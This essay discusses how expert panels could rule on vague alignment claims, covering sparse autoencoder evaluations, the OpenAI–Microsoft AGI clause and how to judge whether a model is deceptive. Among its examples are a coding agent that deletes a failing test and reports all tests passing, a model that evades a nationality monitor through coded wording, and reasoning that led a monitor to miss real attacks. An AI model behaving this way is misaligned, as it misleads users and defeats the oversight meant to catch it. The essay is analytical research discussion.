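# Adjudicating vague claims about AI alignment progress through expert panels

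## Why some claims about alignment need judges

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Checking is hard because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. Developers train a model on large amounts of text and feedback, then have to find out what it has learned to do. They test its behaviour and use interpretability research, which tries to explain that behaviour from the model's internal workings. The results often reach other people as short claims, such as "this interpretability method works" or "this model is deceptive". Developers, funders and regulators act on such claims, although no measurement settles either of these outright.

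### Shared facts, different verdicts

Suppose a team trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activity to flag the model's false statements. The classifier catches 95 of 100 false statements on the team's own test questions, and 60 of 100 in a subject that was absent from its training. When the team suppresses the internal signal that the classifier reads, the model makes false statements as often as before. One reader concludes that the method works, because a monitor that takes little compute and catches most false statements is worth having. Another concludes that it doesn't, because she thinks the signal accompanies false statements without causing them, so the team has explained nothing. She also expects the classifier to do about as poorly in real use as it did in the new subject. The two readers accept the same results but disagree about whether "works" means detecting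 false statements or explaining them.

People can also agree on the evidence for the second claim and still disagree about whether it is true. Suppose a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on its own, is told to get a program through its tests. It deletes the one test that fails and reports that all tests pass. Its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, includes a remark that the user mainly wants to see a clean result. Two investigators accept the log as accurate. One calls this deception, because the report gave the user a false belief and the remark connects the report to the user's reaction. The other sees a habit left over from training, which rewarded passing tests however the model managed it. He considers the report literally true and the single remark weak evidence of intent. More runs would help, because the investigators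 could vary what the user wants and see whether the deletions stop. But they would still have to decide whether a model that misleads people in one task out of two hundred should be called "deceptive".

Both claims are vague because the key word has no agreed test, so informed people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the claim. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, which more data reduces, though most real disputes involve both vagueness and uncertainty.

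The usual remedy is operationalisation, which means replacing a vague claim with observable conditions that count for or against it. People have tried this with the claim that a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects many such proposals. In one, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and specified success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. A list like this narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because a critic can accept that a system passed eight tasks and still deny that those were the right ten.

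Some claims about alignment need judges because researchers usually never get the ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the judges' opinions. A weather forecaster, by contrast, gets it the next morning. The main exception in alignment is the planted-truth case, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden trait so that they can score judges and methods against a known answer.

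Without ground truth, agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. Agreement measures only reliability, which is how consistent repeated or independent judgments of the same case are. Validity is how far a judgment tracks the thing in question. Ten investigators who read only the coding agent's chain of thought might all clear it, with perfect reliability, and all be wrong because the real causes of its behaviour never appear in what it writes.

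### Rulings, surveys and scores

Adjudication is a ruling by named judges on a stated question, from a stated body of evidence, under rules fixed beforehand. A survey of experts also ends in a count of opinions, but respondents bring their own evidence and their own reading of the question. If you ask fifty researchers whether safety benchmarks will soon be "useless", some will take the word to mean that the benchmarks provide no evidence at all, and others that the evidence is too weak to base a release on. The resulting percentage mixes differences of belief with differences in how respondents read the word, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Judges in an adjudication read the same file and answer the same question, so a split among them reflects disagreement about that question.

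A benchmark score is exact, but someone has to decide what it measures. AGI Society gives an example from the tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that a system must explore without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. Both figures are correct, so choosing the one that represents the model takes judgment. So does inferring "general intelligence" from either figure, which ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, explicitly warns against.

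Choosing benchmarks also takes judgment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, out of the Astra launch materials, even though its definition of AGI refers to that kind of work. OpenAI both made the claim and chose the evidence for it, although the omission is not evidence against Astra.

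Expert panels are useful when a decision has to be made before anyone has a good measurement. Where a good measurement exists, a panel is not preferable, because panels are slow and expensive and can be wrong.

Release decisions are the clearest example. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). It still released the model. OpenAI may well have been right to find the decline acceptable, but it was judging its own product. The need for judges could soon become more regular. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter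 than people AI can get*). Somebody would then have to decide at every step whether the safeguards suffice.

Regulators do not currently fill that role before release. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of new models is voluntary and expressly disclaims preclearance, and that the European Commission's evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market. Brockman told reporters that the US government had not asked for any changes. Under such a framework, the absence of requested changes does not amount to a finding that the model is safe.

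Funders face a slower version of the problem when they decide whether a line of interpretability research deserves another three years of funding. Forecasters face it most directly, because a forecasting question needs a resolution, the official ruling on how the question came out. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) included a sketch of a "resolution council" for questions that would otherwise have no source of resolution.

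### Four kinds of question

In 2019 Parallel Forecast, a small forecasting organisation run by Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, had already proposed an AI Forecasting Resolution Council of researchers who would rule on questions that forecasters could not otherwise settle. The organisers intended it for four kinds of question, all of which come up in alignment.

Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened. Lagerros and Goldhaber give the example of a forecast, made in 2000, that by 2020 a program could play superhuman Othello after learning only from games against itself. By 2020 the technology was very plausibly good enough, but nobody had built the program, so a good forecast would count as wrong on a strict reading. Their solution was to ask experts whether an attempt with 2020 technology would have succeeded. A similar question about alignment is whether a model would have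 behaved as honestly if it had not recognised that it was being tested.

Similarity questions are difficult because they require comparing results from different measures. When researchers replace one benchmark with another, someone has to judge whether a score on the new one is better than a score on the old one. If a developer measured sabotage with one set of scenarios last year and a harder set this year, a lower rate of sabotage might reflect a better model or only the change in scenarios.

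Definition-of-terms questions are about where a word stops applying. Two examples from 2019 were what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge", and how much reward shaping (extra rewards that guide a system towards its goal) developers can add before the system is no longer learning from "first principles". The equivalent question for deception is whether a model has deceived anyone if it leaves out a damaging fact but states nothing false.

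Valuation questions ask for an evaluator's assessment. The organisers' example from alignment was how plausible a given evaluator will, in three years, find iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones. "How much did interpretability advance this year?" is also a valuation question. The organisers set two conditions: forecasting the underlying event should generally be easier and take fewer resources than forecasting the evaluator's opinions, and the evaluation should track something that matters.

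The claim "This interpretability method works" can raise four questions at once: what "works" means, whether results on one model are comparable with results on another, what the method would have found in models nobody has tried it on, and how much a partial success is worth. A panel asked to judge the claim as a whole will probably combine its answers to all four in a single verdict.

The council was to have at least five publicly named members with a technical background in AI, drawn from a range of organisations. They would meet roughly once a quarter and settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote. They would record their verdicts in a public dictionary to inform later cases. The *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, the form for submitting a question, asked for the exact wording the council would see and required that forecasters know the same wording.

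But members did not have to give reasons, and the organisers budgeted about three hours of each member's time per batch of questions, plus overhead. That may be enough for scoring forecasts, which mainly requires a definite answer. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know why the judges thought it deceptive, and three hours is too short to read much of the record of a long investigation.

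### The panel that was to verify AGI

The most prominent plan to have experts rule on a vague claim about AI concerned capability rather than alignment. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 the company wrote nearly the same words into its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, as *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports. The definition mattered because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

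A phrase like "most economically valuable work" suits a mission statement better than a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a firmer definition in 2023, under which AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, and notes that OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029.

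As an operationalisation, the threshold gained reliability but lost validity. Accountants can agree on a profit, but a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everybody wants, and a generally intelligent system could earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The threshold wasn't fully reliable either, because the reported test was the *ability* to generate the profits. Until the money came in, the parties would have faced a counterfactual question like the Othello one.

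On 28 October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from a delay. The panel also had no evident way to start a review itself, since the process began with a declaration by OpenAI.

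In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, they amended the agreement again. *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) states that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison reads it as the end of the AGI clause, which seems right, at least for the payments.

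The companies had avoided the need for adjudication by replacing the question with a date and a sum of money. That works for parties who only need to know who pays whom, but not for someone who has to decide whether a model is deceptive, because no date can answer that question.

The question itself came back within five months. At Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, now that no contract depended on it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He also said he personally thought "we're there", but Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society found that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

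### What the companies left unpublished

Nobody can say how the panel would have ruled on Astra, because the companies never published its members, criteria or procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained about this a week after the October announcement, and later statements did not supply the details. The small volunteer council of 2019 had published more of its rules than the two companies did for a decision worth billions.

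The companies did not make clear what question the panel would answer. The February statement referred to a "contractual definition" without quoting it, so outsiders could not tell whether the profit threshold still applied. Even the charter's wording would have needed clarifying, because "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and physical labour might or might not count. The companies also did not say whether the panel would see only OpenAI's own test results or could run new tests on the model itself. That choice matters even more for a ruling on deception, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

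The panel's membership raises the problem of capture, in which a panel's findings favour those who fund it, appoint it or control its access. Both companies had a financial stake in the answer, and the only public safeguard was the word "independent". It would have mattered who chose the experts, who paid them, and whether either company could remove one.

Someone would also have had to set the panel's procedure, including whether the experts voted at once or argued first, whether they needed a bare majority or unanimity, whether AI models could help them through the evidence, and how to check whether a second panel would have ruled the same way. The verdict could have been a simple yes, or a probability with reasons and dissents. The standard would also have needed protection from drift, where what judges count as meeting it changes over time without an announcement. "Economically valuable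 work" in 2030 will differ from that of 2018, partly because AI will have taken over some of it, so a panel would have had to say which year's economy to measure the system against.

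## Writing the question: what it means for an interpretability method to work

Microsoft and OpenAI never published the question their panel was to answer about AGI. A panel on interpretability would also have to draft its question, because "does this method work?" can mean at least five things, and a method can succeed in one sense and fail in another. For example, researchers have argued since early 2025 over sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many nameable features. Much of the argument comes from people answering different questions.

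### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list.

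A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder converts the activations x into a much longer list z of features, almost all of which are zero for any given word. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from the few features that remain, which gives an approximation x̂. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term grows with the reconstruction error and the other term grows with the total activation of the features, so a larger λ makes the network use fewer features.

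Features are named afterwards, when researchers, or more often another language model, look at the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what those texts share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list examples such as the Byzantine Empire and the national debt. Turning a feature up can also change what the model writes. Anthropic did this to make a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers.

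The formula does not reward the network for finding the concepts the model itself uses. Researchers hoped that sparse features would be those concepts.

### Five questions in one word

A panel could split the claim "sparse autoencoders work" into the questions below. It would have to set its thresholds before seeing any results, and other numbers would be just as defensible as the ones used here.

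| Question | Evidence | Comparison | Possible threshold for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match: does the explanation fit what the model computes? | Recovery of features that researchers planted; predictions about the model's behaviour | The same method with its key parts set at random | Recovers most planted features and clearly beats the random version |
| Control: does changing the identified part change behaviour as predicted? | Interventions on new prompts, with checks on unrelated behaviour | Equally large changes to random parts | Predicted change on 80% of prompts, with little effect elsewhere |
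| Advantage: does the method beat a simpler one? | Scores on the same unseen tasks | The best simple method, after equal tuning effort | A higher average score, by more than chance would explain |
| Usefulness: does it help someone do a safety task? | Trials with people who have a real job to do | People with the same time and every other tool | Clearly more successes, without more false alarms |
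| Transfer: does it carry over to new models? | Repeats on models that played no part in its development | Results on the original models | Most of the benefit survives on most new models |

For each question, the panel could answer "yes", "no", "yes, under stated conditions" or "cannot be decided on this evidence". A "no" requires a test that would probably have detected success. If nobody has run such a test, the answer is "cannot be decided", however disappointing the other results look. Judges who choose that answer should name the experiment that would settle the question, since otherwise it becomes an easy way to avoid offending anyone.

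Some of these questions already have formulas. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define three quantities that bear on control. Let M measure a behaviour, such as the share of a model's answers that contain a false statement. Necessity is then

1 − M(with the part disabled) / M(intact model)

If a model makes false statements in 40% of its answers, and in 10% after researchers disable a feature, the feature's necessity is 0.75, because disabling it removed three quarters of the false statements. The imagined classifier caught most of the model's false statements, but its necessity is zero because researchers could suppress its signal without changing how often the model made them. Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that survives when researchers disable everything except the identified part. Specificity is the effect on the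 target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all behaviours tested. If disabling a feature cuts false statements by 30 percentage points and correct arithmetic by 10, its specificity is 30/40, or 0.75.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results, including unfavourable ones, on every dimension of the framework. They concede that any threshold may lack theoretical grounding, and that a method which explains factual recall well may do badly on reasoning. Their protocol includes comparison with simpler methods as a step, but the framework doesn't treat it as a dimension. A panel should probably make this comparison a separate question, because most of the SAE dispute has been about it.

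*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades methods on five tiers, from basic accuracy and relevance at the bottom to discoveries that new experiments confirm at the top. This scale suits someone who wants a single grade, but it fits less well if a method can be useful without matching the model closely, which the SAE debate suggests is possible.

### The 2025 tests against simple methods

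*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on two tasks, using two small Gemma 2 models from Google. The first task was steering, or making a model work a chosen concept into its answers. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scored 1.5, and a zero on any criterion made the whole score zero. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning (further training on examples). The second task was detecting whether a text contained a concept. SAEs did worse on this than a direction computed by subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. The team called SAEs "not competitive" on both tasks.

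Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that would favour SAEs. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had made the front page, and trained classifiers on a model's activations or on its SAE features. A short list of meaningful features should help most when data are scarce or misleading, so they made the tasks difficult by cutting the number of training examples, unbalancing the classes, mislabelling some examples or changing the kind of text between training and testing.

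Their comparison is a good model for a panel because it imitates a real choice. For most conditions, they imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five ordinary methods, who picks whichever does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. A second practitioner had the same five methods plus SAE classifiers. If SAEs help, the second practitioner should do better on the new data. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first. Adding SAE classifiers brought no average gain when data was scarce or unbalanced either. For mislabelled data and changed text, where validation data would mislead the practitioner, the team compared single methods directly, and SAEs again showed no advantage.

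In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that "we really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. A panel should give a negative result extra weight when the researchers hoped for a positive one.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on requests that included some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested them on other jailbreaks. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.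 The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data. Training them further on chats closed about half the gap.

In March 2025 the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. It based the decision on its own results and parallel results from other groups, and said that it did not consider SAEs useless.

These tests support a "no" on the question of advantage, both for steering and for detecting concepts that researchers can specify in advance. They provide much less evidence on whether the features match the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues gave two possible explanations for their result. The SAE may have failed to learn the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no single concept of that kind, in which case the SAE worked as intended. A panel asked about match would have to call this experiment inconclusive.

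### What the defenders were answering

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a similar objection in an online exchange with the DeepMind team. He argued that even a perfect SAE, one that broke all of a model's activity into features people can understand, might not produce classifiers that generalise better to new data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. He proposed a fairer test, in which people read the features' descriptions and choose which ones the classifier may use.

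A member of the team replied that if SAEs are to be justified on practical grounds, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. This is right about advantage. But the same member also took the size of the gap as a sign that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. That claim is about match, and Marks's objection holds against it. Another commenter suggested using features to predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request. This would be better evidence of match, because the model's idea of harm may differ from the one in the researchers' labels.

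Peng and colleagues defended SAEs by arguing that they are better at discovering concepts the researcher could not have named, such as what makes people click on a news headline, than at steering and detection, which start from a concept the researcher already has. In one study, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses about such questions than other methods, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Errors also matter less in discovery, because a researcher can check a suggested concept directly in the data and then stop using the SAE, whereas a faulty feature in a monitor causes errors every time the monitor runs.

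The distinction is plausible, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the negative results had appeared, and the main study was earlier work by members of the same team. A panel would want new discovery tasks, with the comparison specified in advance. One participant in the exchange with Marks doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals and cost less to set up.

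In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended SAEs on the original question of steering. They suspected that the features in *AxBench* had bad labels, so they matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, SAE steering then reached the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, though prompting still did better.

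The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score came from the original set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. The evidence on control is stronger. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the answers contained the intended concept, SAE steering came close to prompting, so turning up a well-labelled feature mostly had the effect expected from its label. They still described steering as controlled damage to the model and thought it less useful in production. A panel could fairly rule "yes, for features selected in this way" on control and "no" on advantage over prompting, from the same experiment.

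### Match and transfer in 2026

Good reconstruction is poor evidence of match. To test match directly, researchers need to know the right features in advance, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In an easier version, where all features were equally common, one design found 99.9% of them, while another found only 3 of the 3,200 but still accounted for about 67% of the variation.

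No such list of true features exists for a real language model, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They fixed one half of the network at random values, or kept the feature patterns close to random starting points, and trained the rest. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on classification with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on precise edits to the model's knowledge.

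Ordinary SAEs may still have learned something real, since even the half-random versions left part of the network free to adapt. But the measure barely separates ordinary SAEs from half-random ones, so it can't settle whether the features match a real model's own concepts. The artificial test shows more clearly that they mostly don't, but this applies to real models only if their activations resemble the artificial ones, which a panel would have to judge.

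Transfer has received less attention than the other questions. Barez and colleagues report that when the same SAE is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. They also note that most of the evidence comes from Llama and Gemma models. The 2025 and 2026 tests described here used models with at most about nine billion parameters, probably far smaller than the models that raise difficult release decisions. Sanchez and Yu would ask for tests on at least dozens of varied tasks and a clear statement of where a method applies. Neither defenders nor critics of SAEs have met that standard on the largest current models.

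By November 2026 the two sides were closer than they had appeared in the headlines of 2025. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a standard tool with systematic failures. They recommend treating the features as one workable approximation among several, and using methods trained on labelled examples when researchers already know which concept they want. In their view, SAEs were designed for open-ended discovery. The DeepMind team had also kept them for exploratory debugging. The two sides still disagree about how much discovery is worth and whether SAEs do it better than tools that require fewer resources.

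### Searching for a planted objective

Whether a method is useful is the question closest to what a safety team needs, and answering it requires people to use the method on a task. In a 2025 auditing exercise, teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Researchers had planted the objective, so the organisers could check each team's answer.

Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning rather than their exact words, proved a good baseline. Marks, an interpretability researcher who worked on the exercise, concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than researchers had realised, and that interpretability beats other approaches on fewer tasks than he had thought.

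A count of successful teams would not have told a panel whether SAEs helped. If nine out of ten teams find the objective with SAEs, and nine out of ten find it with semantic search alone, the panel has learned only that the objective was findable. It needs to compare teams with and without SAEs that have similar skill, the same amount of time and the same other tools. It also needs to know what access the teams had. Someone who can search the training data may have little use for SAEs, while an outside auditor with only the model can't search that data. The panel could answer "no" for the first person and "cannot be decided" for the second.

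Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers who plant an objective can leave concentrated traces of it in the training data, whereas an unwanted objective that arises from ordinary training may have no obvious source. A panel could ask for tests on several objectives planted in different ways, and on some models with nothing planted, so that a team can't appear successful by always reporting a hidden objective.

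Sanchez and Yu describe a similar precaution in a study of heart disease. An algorithm ranked gene interactions, and biologists reviewed a mix of high-ranked, middling and random ones without knowing which had ranked highly. For interpretability, the organisers could give investigators real feature descriptions in some cases and shuffled ones in others. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the benefit of an explanation as the probability that people predict the model's behaviour correctly with it, minus the probability without it. If the shuffled descriptions help as much as the real ones, the descriptions are probably making investigators more confident without teaching them about the model.

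### Precise questions that miss the point

Anyone with the data can check the answer to "Does adding SAE classifiers to the available methods raise the average score on 113 datasets?" But a funder deciding on three more years of SAE research wants to know whether SAEs will help people find dangerous behaviour that they haven't thought to look for. No fixed set of datasets can fully represent that, since whoever compiles it must already have thought of the behaviours in it. A panel that answers only the precise question therefore gives the funder little help. The $100 billion profit threshold for AGI had the same problem, because profit is measurable but doesn't show whether AGI has arrived.

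Judges can read their hopes into the broad question, and a method's supporters can always point to some untested use. Two panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same results because one cares about monitoring and the other about discovery.

A reasonable compromise is to ask the panel the funder's question and provide the answers to the precise questions as evidence. Before seeing any results, the judges would state how much each one should change their answer. They might agree that if SAEs do worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, this counts heavily against SAEs as monitors but only slightly against them as discovery tools. Marks and the DeepMind team argued over roughly this point after the results were in and everyone knew which answer would help their side. If the judges can't agree on the weights beforehand, the question probably still combines two questions and needs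 splitting again.

The precise question is enough for a narrow decision. A developer choosing between two monitors for harmful requests doesn't need a panel, because they can run both on the same new requests and count the errors.

### Replacing the panel with a hard test

Smith and colleagues would use such tests more widely. They argued that if SAEs are ever going to serve ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that was not easy before. They looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues also wanted a real task that would be hard to fake.

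A test applies the same rule to a famous laboratory and an unknown student, and it leaves less room than a panel does for friendship, reputation or funding to affect the result. Once a test exists, applying it to another method takes little extra work. Even failed experiments can be useful later. For example, one in which SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model became part of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. If a panel and a well-made test disagree about whether a classifier catches harmful requests, the test is more likely to be right.

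But someone has to decide that the test is well made, and the SAE dispute includes several tests that nearly went wrong. In the DeepMind team's original data, harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting brackets. The team discovered this using SAEs and cleaned the data, which may have removed a chance for SAEs to prove useful. Jørgensen and Hansen found, when they read through their own results, that the AI judge in *AxBench* sometimes gave answers zero points for a concept they did contain. And the half-random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues nearly matched ordinary ones on measures that the field had treated as evidence of success.

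With hard tests, the panel doesn't have to rule on every new method. It can rule once on whether a test measures the right thing, and that test can then be used on many methods. The panel can automate part of this ruling, for example by running a half-random version of a method and rejecting any test that this version passes. Such controls can't show whether detecting harmful intent in short requests is a fair proxy for finding a hidden objective in a much larger model. The panel would have to decide that by argument and record its reasons so that others can object when the models or tasks change.

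## Ruling on whether a model is deceptive

A hard test for deception would need to score a detector against examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. A panel ruling on a single model would face the same difficulties, because it too would have to decide what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

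The three Google DeepMind researchers limit themselves to strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that gets a date wrong or invents a reference does not deceive anyone in this sense. They also leave out flattery, although it misleads people, because developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and train against it. A strategically deceptive model that recognises a test might defeat such measurements.

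### From stick insects to poker players

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. Passive deception comes from the deceiver's nature, as when a stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but requires no thought about anyone else's mind. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden. The equivalent in AI is a model finetuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Tactical deception, the only level that counts as strategic, means acting to affect someone else's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing. A model that underperforms on a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed would be deceiving tactically.

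Investigators can try to tell a habit from a tactic by changing what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining works. The same approach would help with the coding agent that deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed. Investigators could have the user mention that she keeps her own list of the tests. An agent acting from habit would probably still delete the test and give the same report, whereas one tracking her beliefs should change its report or its method.

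### Three ways to mislabel a case

The first problem is that a trained reflex can look like a deliberate strategy. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. They rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the reason for its choices, or training may have left it with a reflex to describe some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they think knowing would take further investigation.

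Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one prompt from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There are hints of an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which would count as dishonest under MASK. But Gemini also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Writing false sentences is not deceptive when the readers know they are reading fiction. When asked who was likely to have written prompts like these, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

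A prompt can also change what a model believes. The team told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the team found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. With the MASK prompts, a request to stop role-playing almost always worked. A judge who compared Gemini's answers with and without the instruction would see a contradiction and might call it a lie, although Gemini was arguably reporting what the instruction had led it to believe.

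### Five partial remedies

Smith and colleagues considered five ways round these problems and found each of them useful but insufficient.

One approach is to look for statements that the model believes are false, and to ignore whether it intends to deceive. Experimenters can produce such statements more easily than intentional deception. But judges would still have to establish what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the phrase changes the right answer. This approach could also miss the coding agent, whose report was literally true.

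Another option is to label deception using the model's chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. But this rule would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intent, and a detector that did well against these labels might only be recognising text that describes scheming. More capable models may also learn to deceive without writing the plan down.

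Researchers could instead give a panel planted-truth cases by training a model to lie or to hold a belief they chose. For example, they can train it on invented documents about a world in which some false claim is true. The model sometimes comes to believe the claim and sometimes doesn't, and researchers have to check this with the same methods they would use for any other belief. Training a model to lie may only teach it to give false answers by reflex. The panel therefore knows what the researchers trained for, which may differ from what the model learned.

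The fourth remedy is to study behaviour that arises without such staging, especially in agents. This behaviour usually has more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. The last remedy is to develop a detector on simple cases and hope that it carries over to strategic ones. It might, but showing that it had would require confirmed examples of strategic deception.

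A problem about belief underlies all five. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. This often works with animals, because researchers know roughly what an animal wants and can infer its beliefs from its actions, but they are often unsure of both the wants and the beliefs of a language model. A chatbot also does little except talk, so when it contradicts itself, nothing shows which statement it believed. An agent is easier to catch, because its actions can contradict its words. In 2026 several agents took such actions against real people and companies.

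### The evidence a panel can ask for

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) uses four kinds of evidence about why its Claude models attacked real systems, and describes the weaknesses of each.

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought because it suggests explanations they might not have considered. But it doesn't include everything that influences the model, and it can mislead readers. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed its worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

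Investigators can also stop a recorded run at some point, insert a question and see how the model answers. The answer depends heavily on the wording, and "What's going on?" often produces a different account from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The supposed audience may matter too. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning is least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie.

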